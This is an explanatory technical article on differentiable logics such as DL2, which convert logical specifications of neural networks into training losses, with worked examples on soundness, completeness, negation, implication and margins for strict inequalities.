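# Turning logical specifications of neural networks into training losses, and what a zero loss proves

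## What does it mean to train a network on a logical specification?

A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a logical formula about a neural network into a number, called the logical loss, for training to lower. The formula, or specification, is a statement about the network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false of a given network, such as "the correct class scores above every other class". Engineers add the logical loss to the loss that measures how well the network fits its data, hoping that training will find a network that both fits the data and satisfies the formula. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019) described one of the first systems of this kind for machine learning, and later papers still compare their logics with it.

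### Networks, losses and logits

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x (the pixels of an image, say, or the sensor readings of an aircraft) and returns another list of numbers. What it returns depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. Training means choosing θ. The raw material is a set of pairs, each an input with its desired output, and a loss function gives each pair a penalty that grows as the network's output departs from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. Since the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, a gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

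new θ = θ − η · (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here η is a small positive step size. Training repeats the step many times, usually on a small batch of data each time.

A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck gives a photo of a dog the logits 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5. The network picks the class with the highest logit, so it wrongly answers cat. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, which gives about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here about 1.02. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so dog has the highest logit exactly when it has the highest probability. Fischer and colleagues evaluate such statements on logits because probabilities cause numerical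 problems.

### Three example specifications

The simplest example is the ranking rule from the opening paragraph. Write z_c for the logit of the correct class c. The rule is then

z_c > z_j for every class j other than c.

With ten classes, the rule is nine comparisons joined by "and". A comparison between two real-valued terms is called an atom. For the dog photo, one atom is true (1.5 > −0.5) and the other is false (1.5 > 2.0), so the whole formula is false. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses ≥ instead of >, so a tie for first place satisfies its version of the rule but violates the strict one.

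Robustness is the most studied example. Small changes to an input, such as a slight change in some pixels, should leave the output the same, or nearly so. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define it around a given input x̂ as follows (they write ε for the radius, here r):

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote distance, and δ is the largest change in the output that the engineer allows. If δ were 0, the outputs would have to be identical. Other versions let the logits change and require only that the correct class have the highest logit throughout the region.

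The remaining example comes from control. ACAS Xu is a well-known neural controller for avoiding mid-air collisions, and Flinkow and colleagues use it to illustrate prior knowledge that engineers hold independently of any data: in certain regions of the input space, certain commands must never come out. Suppose that a controller issues whichever command has the highest score. A schematic rule for a region R and a forbidden command b is then

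for every x in R, z_j > z_b for at least one other command j.

The atoms look like those of the ranking rule, but "or" joins them, so the specification holds as long as at least one command beats the forbidden one.

### One input, or every input in a region

Robustness and the controller rule both begin with "for every x", while the ranking rule, as written above, concerns a single input. Without its quantifier, robustness is also a formula about one input, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ, and we can check whether it holds by running the network on x and x̂ and comparing the results. The quantified formula covers infinitely many inputs, so finitely many successful runs do not confirm it.

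The gap between satisfying a rule at sampled points and satisfying it throughout a region can be very wide. Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using only the ordinary prediction loss. The rule was that the correct logit should be the largest everywhere within radius 0.2 of a test image. At random points in these regions, it held 94.0% of the time. They then took a random subset of the test images and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region or find a counterexample. The verifier confirmed the rule for 0% of the regions and never ran out of time, so it had refuted the rule around every image it checked.

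From here on, "formula" means a formula at one fixed input, unless it begins with "for every". The rules of a differentiable logic apply mostly to these fixed-input formulas. The quantifier "for every" must be handled separately, either by searching for counterexamples or by proof.

### Why data alone do not enforce the rule

Those digit classifiers were 97.6% accurate on the test set, so their training had worked in the ordinary sense. But the prediction loss is an average over a finite set of examples. It doesn't directly constrain the network's behaviour between those examples, and it can be low even when the network is badly wrong on a few of them. A rule that no label expresses has no effect on the loss. Ślusarz and colleagues say that most networks do not learn the property from the data, and they consider this the biggest obstacle to verification, ahead of the amount of computation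 a verifier needs. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) makes the same complaint about domain knowledge in general, and points out that in safety-critical uses such knowledge amounts to a requirement on the model.

Networks learn some rules from data much better than others. Fischer and colleagues tested a rule like "an image of a car should get a higher score for truck than for dog" on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Networks trained on cross-entropy alone satisfied it in 93.67% of cases when it applied only to the images themselves, but in 50.47% when it had to hold for every valid image in a neighbourhood. They never satisfied a stricter rule, which required high probability for the correct label throughout the neighbourhood, although their prediction accuracy was 92.18%.

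### From true or false to a number

To fix this, we can put the rule itself into the loss, but the penalty can't simply be 1 when the formula is false and 0 when it is true. Gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss, and this penalty's slope is zero at almost every setting of the weights. In the example, raising the dog logit from 1.5 to 1.6 leaves the formula false and the penalty at 1. At the exact point where the formula's truth value changes, the penalty jumps and has no slope. The penalty therefore provides no training signal, whether the network is nearly right or badly wrong.

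A logical loss replaces the true-or-false verdict with a degree of violation. For the atom "dog scores at least as high as cat", a natural choice is the shortfall, which is 0.5 in the example and drops to 0.4 after the change, so training now has a slope to follow. Fischer and colleagues start from the problem of finding weights that minimise the probability of a violation, which involves a true-or-false indicator, and replace the indicator with the translated loss. The translation covers atoms and the "and", "or" and "not" that combine them.

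### The combined objective

A logical loss on its own would not produce a useful classifier. A network that returns the same output for every input is perfectly robust. Training therefore minimises a sum, averaged over the data:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · logical loss

The weight λ, a positive number, sets the exchange rate between the two terms. They have no common unit: cross-entropy comes from a logarithm of a probability, while a logical loss may come from distances between images or differences between logits. If λ is too small, the gradient step all but ignores the specification; if it is too large, accuracy suffers. Flinkow and colleagues avoid a hand-picked constant and recompute λ from the lengths of the two gradients:

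λ = α · (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the logical gradient)

α is fixed at 0.5. If the prediction gradient has length 1 and the logical gradient has length 4, λ is 0.125, and the logical gradient multiplied by λ is half as long as the prediction gradient. This scaling makes comparisons between logics fairer, since a logic cannot outperform others merely because its losses are large numbers.

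The logical term needs no labels when the rule doesn't refer to them, so it is useful where labels are scarce. Fischer and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with labels for only a fifth of the training images. On a further 60% they applied only the rule that the total probability of each family of classes, such as baby, boy, girl, man and woman, must be close to 0 or close to 1. The share of test cases that satisfied the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40%.

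The same system did less well with a rule that limits how fast the logits may change as the input changes, applied across whole neighbourhoods in a set of clothing images. Compliance rose from 0% to 98.64%, but accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%. Because the total loss is a sum, training can reduce one term while the other grows, so a low total does not show that the specification holds. A total of 0.3 could be 0.3 of prediction loss and no violation, or 0.1 of prediction loss with the rest from violations. Any guarantee has to come from the logical loss taken separately. The value of λ affects which network training finds, but not what a zero logical loss proves, because multiplying a positive loss by a positive number never gives zero.

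Some of the systems in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues guarantee that the network satisfies the constraints by building them into one of its layers. This restricts the form the constraints can take. Loss-based training works with a wide range of formulas and any architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network complies.

### Sound, complete and exact

Suppose that training has finished and the logical loss at some input is zero. Whether the formula is true there depends on the translation. At a fixed input there are four possible combinations of verdict and loss:

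| | Loss is zero | Loss is positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula is true** | Verdict and loss agree | Cannot happen if the translation is complete |
| **Formula is false** | Cannot happen if the translation is sound | Verdict and loss agree |

A translation is sound if a zero loss implies that the formula is true, complete if a true formula implies a zero loss, and exact if it is both. Fischer and colleagues claim that DL2 is exact. They state a theorem that its loss is zero if and only if the network satisfies the constraint.

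Neither soundness nor completeness is much use without some attention to the other. A loss that always equals 1 is sound because it is never wrongly zero, and one that always equals 0 is complete because every network that satisfies the rule gets a zero loss. When a zero loss is used to certify a network, an unsound translation can certify one that breaks the rule. An incomplete translation can fail to certify a network that satisfies the rule, and training may keep adjusting the network to meet a rule it already satisfies.

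### Differences between papers

The definitions above assume losses that are never negative, with truth at zero. Much of the literature uses other scales:

| Logic | Range of values | Where truth lies |
|---|---|---|
| DL2, original form | 0 to ∞ | at 0 |
| DL2 with the sign reversed | −∞ to 0 | at 0 |
| Fuzzy logics | 0 to 1 | at 1 |
| Signal Temporal Logic (STL) | −∞ to ∞ | on the positive side |
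| Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) | −∞ to ∞ | at or below 0 |

Ślusarz and colleagues reversed DL2 so that higher would mean truer in every logic they compared. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the STL value of the robustness atom is δ minus the distance between the two outputs. With δ = 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives 0.3 and a distance of 0.7 gives −0.2, so higher values are better, the opposite of a loss. Flinkow and colleagues flip the sign of STL before they train with it.

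Papers also differ in what they mean by "sound". Ślusarz and colleagues call a logic sound if every formula that gets the value "true" has a proof in Gentzen's calculus for intuitionistic logic. In the soundness theorem of Flinkow and colleagues, a formula is true if and only if its value is at most zero, which is closer to exactness in the sense above. Their theorem covers only a limiting case of their logic, not the smooth version they use in training.

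Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, deliberately loosen both terms. They call a logic sound if a *low* loss guarantees satisfaction, and complete if a network that satisfies the specification gets a low loss. They do this because they object to the whole approach of DL2. In practice, they argue, the loss is never exactly zero, so a theorem about zero has little use. This seems fair for the average loss over a training set, but too strong for a single formula at a single input. Fischer and colleagues also use their translation to search for inputs that satisfy a formula. That search stops when the loss reaches zero, and it usually did so within 40 seconds.

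## How are comparisons and logical connectives turned into a loss?

DL2 assigns a loss to each atom of a formula, then combines these losses at each connective to get the loss of the whole formula. The rules are simplest for non-strict formulas, which contain only the comparisons ≤, ≥ and = and the connectives "and" and "or". Below, L(A) is the loss of a formula A for a fixed input and fixed weights.

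### Comparisons

The loss of an inequality is the amount by which it fails:

L(a ≤ b) = max(a − b, 0)

The loss for a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0). With a = 5 and b = 3 the loss is 2, and with a = 3 and b = 5 the difference is −2, so the loss is 0. The function max(u, 0) is called a hinge because its graph is flat until u = 0 and then rises with slope 1. The comparison a ≥ b is the same as b ≤ a. DL2 treats a = b as both a ≤ b and b ≤ a and adds their losses. At most one of these two hinges is above zero, so the total is |a − b|. A strict comparison a < b needs more than the hinge, because the hinge is already zero when a equals b, where the comparison is false.

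Fischer and colleagues allow both sides of a comparison to be any real-valued terms that are differentiable almost everywhere, so the hinge measures a violation in the terms' own units. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the false atom 21 ≤ 20 therefore has a loss of 1 and the false atom 21000 ≤ 20000 has a loss of 1000, although the left side is 5% too large in both. When they train with fuzzy logics, they divide the overshoot by the combined size of the two terms plus a small constant, which gives about 0.024 in both cases.

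The hinge predates DL2. Fischer and colleagues compare their rule for ≤ with the one that *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) used for linear constraints. A hinge-loss Markov random field is a probability distribution over many variables, each between 0 and 1, in which a configuration becomes less probable the more it violates a set of weighted rules. Bach and colleagues started from logical clauses, each of which gets its full score once some linear function of the variables reaches 1. They called the shortfall the "distance to satisfaction". The linear function need not come from a clause, so they extended the idea to any linear constraint ℓ(y) ≤ 0, with max(ℓ(y), 0) as the penalty. As in DL2, they built equalities from two inequalities. The most probable configuration has the smallest weighted sum of these penalties.

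Linearity made that sum convex, so standard methods can find its global minimum. DL2's terms can take any real value and can be non-linear, so its loss is not guaranteed to be convex. For example, a network's logits are not linear in its weights.

Bach and colleagues also offer a squared hinge, which works better when requirements conflict. Suppose one rule requires y₁ ≥ 0.9, another requires y₂ ≥ 0.6, and the two variables may not add up to more than 1. With plain hinges, every split from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) has a total loss of 0.5, so the loss doesn't favour the variable with the stronger evidence. With squared hinges, the loss has a single minimum at (0.65, 0.35), where each variable falls short of its requirement by 0.25. The squared hinge is zero at exactly the same points as the plain one, so using it in DL2 would change only the path training takes, not what a zero loss proves.

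### "And" as a sum, "or" as a product

The two connectives have one rule each:

L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B)

L(A or B) = L(A) · L(B)

Two non-negative numbers add up to zero exactly when both are zero, just as "and" is true exactly when both of its parts are true. A product of real numbers is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero, which matches "or" in the same way. These two facts are enough to show that the translation is exact for non-strict formulas.

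The loss of every non-strict formula is non-negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula is true. The proof is by induction on how the formula is built.

- **Inequalities.** max(a − b, 0) is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when a − b ≤ 0, which is what a ≤ b means. An equality is two inequalities joined by "and", so the next case covers it.
- **"And".** Suppose that the claim holds for A and for B. Then L(A) + L(B) is non-negative. It is zero exactly when both losses are zero, hence exactly when A and B are both true.
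- **"Or".** Under the same assumption, L(A) · L(B) is non-negative. It is zero exactly when at least one loss is zero, hence exactly when A or B is true.

Every non-strict formula is built from atoms by finitely many uses of "and" and "or", so the claim holds for all of them. The "and" case depends on the non-negativity half of the claim. Without it, losses of 3 and −3 would add up to zero even though the first part is violated by 3. In a logic with both positive and negative values, a zero sum therefore doesn't prove that both parts are true.

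The argument applies to any terms, from a network of any size, but it requires exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, the usual number format for training, a product of seven factors of 10⁻⁷ rounds to zero, so a program could report a zero loss for an "or" of seven parts that are all slightly false.

### A worked example

Take a network with three classes and the logits z = (1.0, 1.4, 1.2), and the formula

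(z₁ ≥ z₂) and (z₁ ≥ z₃ or z₃ ≤ 0).

In words, class 1 must score at least as high as class 2, and also at least as high as class 3 unless class 3 scores zero or less. All three atoms are false:

| Atom | Hinge | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ z₂ | max(1.4 − 1.0, 0) | 0.4 |
| z₁ ≥ z₃ | max(1.2 − 1.0, 0) | 0.2 |
| z₃ ≤ 0 | max(1.2 − 0, 0) | 1.2 |

The loss of the whole formula is 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64.

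Near this point all three hinges are on their sloping part, so we can drop the maxima and write the loss as

(z₂ − z₁) + (z₃ − z₁) · z₃.

The gradient with respect to (z₁, z₂, z₃) is (−1 − z₃, 1, z₃ + (z₃ − z₁)) = (−2.2, 1, 1.4). A gradient descent step moves in the opposite direction, so it raises z₁ and lowers z₂ and z₃.

The entry for z₁ is the largest because z₁ occurs in two atoms. Raising z₁ by 0.01 lowers each atom's loss by 0.01, and the product multiplies the second reduction by 1.2, so the total loss falls by 0.022. The logit z₂ occurs only in the first atom, outside any product, so its slope is 1. The logit z₃ can make the "or" true by dropping below z₁, which is 0.2 away, or below zero, which is 1.2 away. The product weights each disjunct's slope by the other's loss, so the nearer target contributes 1.2 to the slope for z₃ and the farther one contributes 0.2.

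If we could move the logits directly with a step size of 0.05, the loss would reach zero after three steps:

| Step | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.400 | 1.200 | 0.640 | (−2.2, 1, 1.4) |
| 1 | 1.110 | 1.350 | 1.130 | 0.263 | (−2.13, 1, 1.15) |
| 2 | 1.217 | 1.300 | 1.073 | 0.084 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 1.267 | 1.250 | 1.073 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

After the second step, z₁ exceeds z₃, so the "or" is true, its product is zero, and z₃ stops moving. The remaining steps only have to close the gap between z₁ and z₂. Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. The chain rule multiplies the loss's slope with respect to each of the three logits by that logit's slope with respect to each weight, and a weight change that raises z₁ may also raise z₂.

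### Negation

DL2 has no numerical rule for "not". To compute the loss of "not A" exactly from the loss of A, a function would have to send 0 to a positive number and every positive number to 0. Such a function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient there is zero and can't guide training. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to DL2's range of values, in which only 0 means true and every positive number means false.

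The loss does not record by how much a formula is true. The atoms 0 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ 5 both have a loss of zero, but their negations, 0 > 1 and 0 > 5, are false by 1 and by 5. The loss of a negation therefore can't be computed from the loss of the original formula alone, because the same input, zero, would have to give two different results.

So DL2 rewrites the formula before translating it, and pushes each "not" inward until it reaches an atom:

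| Before | After |
|---|---|
| not (A and B) | (not A) or (not B) |
| not (A or B) | (not A) and (not B) |
| not (not A) | A |
| not (a ≤ b) | a > b |
| not (a = b) | a ≠ b |

The first two lines are De Morgan's laws. Every rewriting step either moves a "not" closer to the atoms or removes it, so the process ends, and the number of atoms stays the same. Applied to the negation of the worked example, it gives

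(z₁ < z₂) or (z₁ < z₃ and z₃ > 0).

All three comparisons are now strict, as happens whenever we negate a non-strict formula, so the exactness proof above does not cover the result. The method also requires the atoms to be explicit comparisons. Slusarz and colleagues note that logics that take the values of atoms from an outside source could use the same method only if that source also supplied values for the negated atoms.

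### Implication

Many specifications have the form "if A, then B". DL2 rewrites them as "(not A) or B", so the loss is L(not A) · L(B). The second bracket of the worked example, "z₃ ≤ 0 or z₁ ≥ z₃", is the rewritten form of "if z₃ > 0, then z₁ ≥ z₃".

An implication is true whenever its condition A is false, and the loss preserves this property. Training can therefore satisfy the rule by making B true or by making A false. In the example, pushing z₃ down to zero would satisfy the rule, even if z₁ were still lower. This is logically valid, but it may not be what the engineer wanted.

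Training can satisfy "if A, then B" by making A false only if A depends on the network's output. In the car, truck and dog rule of Fischer and colleagues, A concerns the label, which training can't change. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan wanted to compare different kinds of implication, and an all-or-nothing condition is useless for that, so they used a condition that depends on the network's output. Their rule requires truck to be at least as probable as dog if the probability of car is at least 0.1. Training can therefore satisfy the rule by lowering the probability of car.

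The product rule can even favour this. Suppose the network gives car a probability of 0.12, truck 0.05 and dog 0.35. The condition would become false if car fell by just over 0.02, whereas truck is 0.30 below dog. The loss is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. Its slope is 0.30 for car and 0.02 in size for truck and for dog. If we ignore how softmax ties the three probabilities together, the logical loss therefore lowers car fifteen times as strongly as it raises truck or lowers dog. On pictures of cars, the prediction loss counteracts this by raising car.

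In 2023 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues on CIFAR-10, training with DL2 raised compliance with this kind of rule only from 48.65% to 52.21%. A fuzzy logic that also rewrites implication as "(not A) or B" reached 72.94%. These figures count an implication as satisfied whichever way the network satisfied it. Flinkow and colleagues think a poor choice of λ is the most likely explanation for DL2's lower score, so the result is only weak evidence against the product rule itself.

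*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* gives DL2 a different implication, which avoids negation altogether. With the sign turned back to that of a loss, it is

L(A implies B) = max(L(B) − L(A), 0).

If A and B have exact translations, this rule is sound, because when A is true, L(A) is zero and the loss can be zero only if B is also true. The rule isn't complete, because a true implication can have a positive loss. If L(A) is 0.1 and L(B) is 0.5, both are false, so the implication is true, but its loss is 0.4. Training can also still lower the loss in an unwanted way, by making A more false.

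The negation of an implication matters too, because the search for counterexamples minimises the loss of the negated specification. Fischer and colleagues consider the rule "if no pixel of z differs from x by more than r, the correct logit at z exceeds δ". A counterexample z must stay within r of x and keep that logit at or below δ, which gives the loss

max(‖x − z‖∞ − r, 0) + max(logit − δ, 0),

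where ‖x − z‖∞ is the largest change in any pixel. They found this sum hard to minimise, because its terms differ in magnitude and the optimiser greedily reduces one at the expense of the other. Their remedy was to take the distance condition out of the loss and enforce it by moving z back into the allowed region after each step.

### Equivalent formulas with different losses

The rules read a formula as it is written, so two formulas that are true in exactly the same cases can have different losses. The simplest examples are repetitions:

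L(A and A) = 2 · L(A)

L(A or A) = L(A)²

If L(A) is 0.4, the losses for "A and A" and "A or A" are 0.8 and 0.16. If L(A) is 3, they are 6 and 9. Repeating a whole formula with "and" does little harm when the trainer sets λ from the lengths of the gradients, as Flinkow and colleagues do in their 2026 paper, because λ then halves as the logical gradient doubles. Repeating only part of a formula does matter, because "A and A and B" gives A twice the weight that "A and B" does. A similar imbalance can arise without repetition. For a network with 100 classes, the ranking rule contributes 99 atoms to the sum, so a rule with a single atom may have very little effect by comparison.

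Squaring the loss L(A) slows training when A is nearly satisfied. The slope of L(A)² is 2 · L(A) times the slope of L(A), so it shrinks as L(A) approaches zero.

Reordering or regrouping the terms of a sum or a product doesn't change the loss. Replacing "A or (B and C)" by "(A or B) and (A or C)" doesn't change it either, since multiplication distributes over addition. The other distributive law of logic, which replaces "A and (B or C)" by "(A and B) or (A and C)", does change the loss. In the worked example, where A, B and C have losses 0.4, 0.2 and 1.2, it raises the total from 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64 to 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. The gradient changes from (−2.2, 1, 1.4) to (−3.8, 2.2, 2.2), so gradient descent lowers z₂ and z₃ equally fast, whereas before it lowered z₃ faster.

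Engineers can exploit this dependence. When Fischer and colleagues search for an input that meets a condition such as ‖a‖∞ < b, they replace that condition with |aᵢ| < b for each entry of a. They say this makes such searches much faster. For example, if a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and b = 0.2, the original condition has a loss of 0.3 and a nonzero slope only for the first entry. The rewritten one has a loss of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and nonzero slopes for the first two entries, both of which have to shrink.

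More terms are not always better. In one of their searches, for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, requiring every pixel value to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 atoms. They pass these limits directly to the optimiser instead, which leaves 11 terms in the loss.

None of these choices affects exactness. A non-strict formula has zero loss exactly where it is true, so equivalent non-strict formulas have zero loss at the same points. At other points, their gradients differ in size and direction.

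### Maximum and minimum

An alternative is to use the maximum of the two losses for "and" and the minimum for "or". The same induction still works, because the maximum of two non-negative numbers is zero exactly when both are zero, and the minimum is zero exactly when at least one is. Repeating a condition also no longer changes the loss, since max(u, u) and min(u, u) both equal u. The minimum also avoids a problem with the product, which can give "A or B" a larger loss than A alone, even though "A or B" is easier to satisfy. If A has a loss of 3 and B has a loss of 4, the product gives "A or B" a loss of 12, while the minimum gives 3.

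The price is in the gradient. For the worked example the two schemes give:

| | Sum and product | Maximum and minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64 | max(0.4, min(0.2, 1.2)) = 0.4 |
| Gradient | (−2.2, 1, 1.4) | (−1, 1, 0) |

With maximum and minimum, only the atom z₁ ≥ z₂ affects the gradient, and z₃ receives no gradient until the larger violation has shrunk to the size of the smaller one. Capucci and colleagues say that this leads to fragile results. The norm ‖a‖∞ is also a maximum, and Fischer and colleagues gained speed by replacing it with a sum when they rewrote ‖a‖∞ < b.

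Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a logic for gradient training. They wanted its "and" to be idempotent, meaning that "A and A" has the same value as A, and shadow-lifting, meaning that an improvement in either part always improves the whole. In 2020 they proved that no operation with both properties can also be associative, meaning that the way terms are grouped doesn't change the value.

If shadow-lifting means that the combined loss f(u, v) strictly increases in both u and v, the proof is short. Idempotence and associativity give

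f(u, v) = f(f(u, u), v) = f(u, f(u, v)).

Since f strictly increases in its second argument, equal results with the same first argument require equal second arguments, so v = f(u, v). The same reasoning with f(v, v) as the second argument gives u = f(u, v). Any two numbers u and v would then be equal, which is impossible.

Every definition of "and" therefore lacks at least one desirable property. The sum is not idempotent, and the maximum is not shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their logic, so they had to define "and" for a whole list of parts at once.

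In practice, the choice between a sum and a maximum for "and" may make only a modest difference. In a 2023 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks to recognise German traffic signs under a rule that each family of signs, such as speed limits, must be either very likely or very unlikely. Compliance was 49.97% without the rule, 77.25% with DL2's sum, and 74.20% with a fuzzy logic whose "and" takes the truth value of the less true part, which corresponds to taking the maximum of the losses. The gap between the last two can't be attributed to "and" alone, because the two logics also score atoms and "or" differently and were trained with different values of λ. Flinkow and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen λ can make an operator that should do badly outperform those that should do best.

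## Why does a strict inequality need a margin?

The plain hinge isn't sound for strict comparisons, which appear in two of the three example specifications (the ranking rule and the controller rule). Writing only non-strict rules wouldn't avoid the problem, because the search for counterexamples negates them. For instance, to find a counterexample to z₁ ≥ z₂, Fischer and colleagues have to minimise a loss for z₁ < z₂.

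We call b − a the slack of the atom b > a. The atom is true exactly when its slack is positive.

### No continuous loss is exact

Suppose a loss for b > a is continuous and complete. When a = 0, the inequality is true for b = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so by completeness the loss is zero at each of these values. The values approach 0, so by continuity the loss is also zero at b = 0. But 0 > 0 is false, so the loss is not sound.

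A continuous loss cannot be zero exactly when b > a. The points where a continuous function equals zero form a closed set, meaning one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The pairs (a, b) with b > a form an open set, meaning that every point in it can move a little in any direction without leaving it. An exact loss would make these two sets the same, but the only sets in the plane that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole plane.

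Training changes a and b only by changing the weights, but the same obstacle arises. Suppose the weights move in a straight line from a setting where the atom is true to one where it is false. The slack starts positive and ends at zero or below, so if a and b depend continuously on the weights, there is a first point where it equals zero. The atom is true at every earlier point, so a complete loss is zero at all those points. Because the loss is continuous, it is also zero at the point of equality, where the atom is false. The only exceptions are comparisons that hold for every setting of the weights or for none, such as e^θ > 0 or θ² < 0. A constant loss is exact for these, but training can't change whether they hold.

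The argument also shows that every continuous sound loss penalises some networks that obey the rule. Such a loss is positive at equality, so by continuity it is also positive at nearby points, some of which satisfy b > a. A designer can narrow this band of points but can't remove it.

This obstacle doesn't arise for b ≥ a, because the points where it holds form a closed set. It also doesn't arise when a and b are integers, because b > a then means b − a ≥ 1, and max(a − b + 1, 0) is zero exactly when b > a.

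### Four rules compared

The table gives the loss of b > a under four rules, at two slacks where the atom is false (−0.05 and 0) and two where it is true (0.05 and 0.2). The margin ε is 0.1.

| Rule | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Sound | Complete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Hinge plus ξ = 1 at equality | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
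| Hinge with margin ε = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Hinge plus K = 0.1 on every violation | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |

The plain hinge treats b > a as b ≥ a, so it accepts ties. Exact ties between logits are rare in ordinary networks, but a degenerate network whose last-layer weights and biases are all zero gives every class the logit 0. The plain hinge then gives the ranking rule a loss of zero on every image. If ties are acceptable, the specification can use ≥ instead, as Flinkow and colleagues did in 2026. The hinge then matches the rule exactly, but the rule is weaker.

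The rule in the last row adds a constant K to every violation, including ties. Search-based software testing uses rules like this to generate inputs that make a program take a chosen branch. It minimises a "branch distance", which measures how far a run was from taking that branch. A search that only compares the losses of candidate inputs doesn't need a slope, so it can tolerate the jump, and K keeps the loss of a candidate that barely fails clearly above the loss of one that passes. For integers, this rule with K = 1 gives the same values as the margin rule with ε = 1.

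Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, and the margin rule differs from the other three in where that slope becomes zero. At a slack of −0.05, all four losses fall at the same rate as the slack grows, but at 0.05 only the margin loss still has a slope. Suppose each training step raises the slack by 0.02, starting from −0.05. With the margin, training continues for eight steps, to a slack of 0.11. With any of the other rules, it stops after three steps, at 0.01, and the next update for a different image could easily violate the inequality again.

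The constants ξ and K therefore do not change the gradient of a single atom, or of several atoms joined by "and", except at exact ties. They can change the gradient of an "or", because DL2 multiplies the slope of each part by the loss of the other. Whenever one part is violated, K strengthens the gradient towards satisfying the other, while ξ does so only at a tie.

### DL2's published rule and its theorem

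DL2 uses the rule in the second row. Fischer and colleagues first define a loss for ≠ and then treat a < b as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b":

L(a ≠ b) = ξ · [a = b]

L(a < b) = max(a − b, 0) + ξ · [a = b]

The square bracket equals 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise, and ξ is a positive constant. Both terms of the second loss are non-negative, and their sum is zero exactly when a ≤ b and a ≠ b, which means a < b. The induction for non-strict formulas therefore extends to strict ones.

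Theorem 1 of the DL2 paper states that the loss is zero if and only if the formula is true. This is correct for the published rules because of the ξ rule. If an implementation uses a margin instead, a zero loss still implies that the formula is true, but a true formula can have a positive loss.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility argument, because the ξ rule is discontinuous. Fischer and colleagues require the loss only to be differentiable almost everywhere, which allows a jump along the line a = b. As the slack rises through −0.05, −0.01 and −0.001, the loss falls to 0.001. It then jumps to 1 at equality and drops to 0 once the slack is positive. The ξ term is constant on each side of the jump, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the tie, where it has no slope. The update at the tie therefore depends on the slope that the software assigns to the corner of the hinge.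 If that slope is 0, the update leaves the tied pair unchanged, even though its loss is 1.

Fischer and colleagues used ξ = 1 in all their experiments and found that its value had little effect. We should expect this, because ξ enters the loss only when the two sides of the inequality are exactly equal.

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, the letter ε stands for DL2's ξ. It multiplies the same bracket and is not a margin, so increasing it doesn't increase the slack the loss requires. The paper's printed rule for strict comparisons also has its sides swapped. It defines r₁ < r₂ as "r₂ ≤ r₁ and r₂ ≠ r₁", which means r₂ < r₁, so anyone who copied it literally would train a network towards the opposite of the specification.

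### The margin

The margin rule is

L(b > a) = max(a − b + ε, 0), with ε > 0.

The loss max(0, a + ε − b), with ε > 0, is the ordinary hinge for the non-strict comparison b ≥ a + ε. It is zero exactly when b exceeds a by at least ε, so it is sound for the strict inequality b > a. It is not complete, because when b exceeds a by less than ε, the inequality is true but the loss is positive. At a tie, the loss is ε and gradient descent pushes the two terms apart. The same induction, applied only in the direction from zero loss to truth, extends soundness to whole formulas.

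Making ε smaller narrows the band. If a network satisfies a strict comparison at each of finitely many inputs, the loss is zero at all of them for any positive ε no larger than the smallest slack. But the smallest slack varies between networks and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed positive ε works for every network. At ε = 0, the rule becomes the plain hinge and is no longer sound.

Fischer and colleagues also wrote margins directly into some of their specifications. Their rule for images of cars is, in full,

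truck logit > dog logit + δ.

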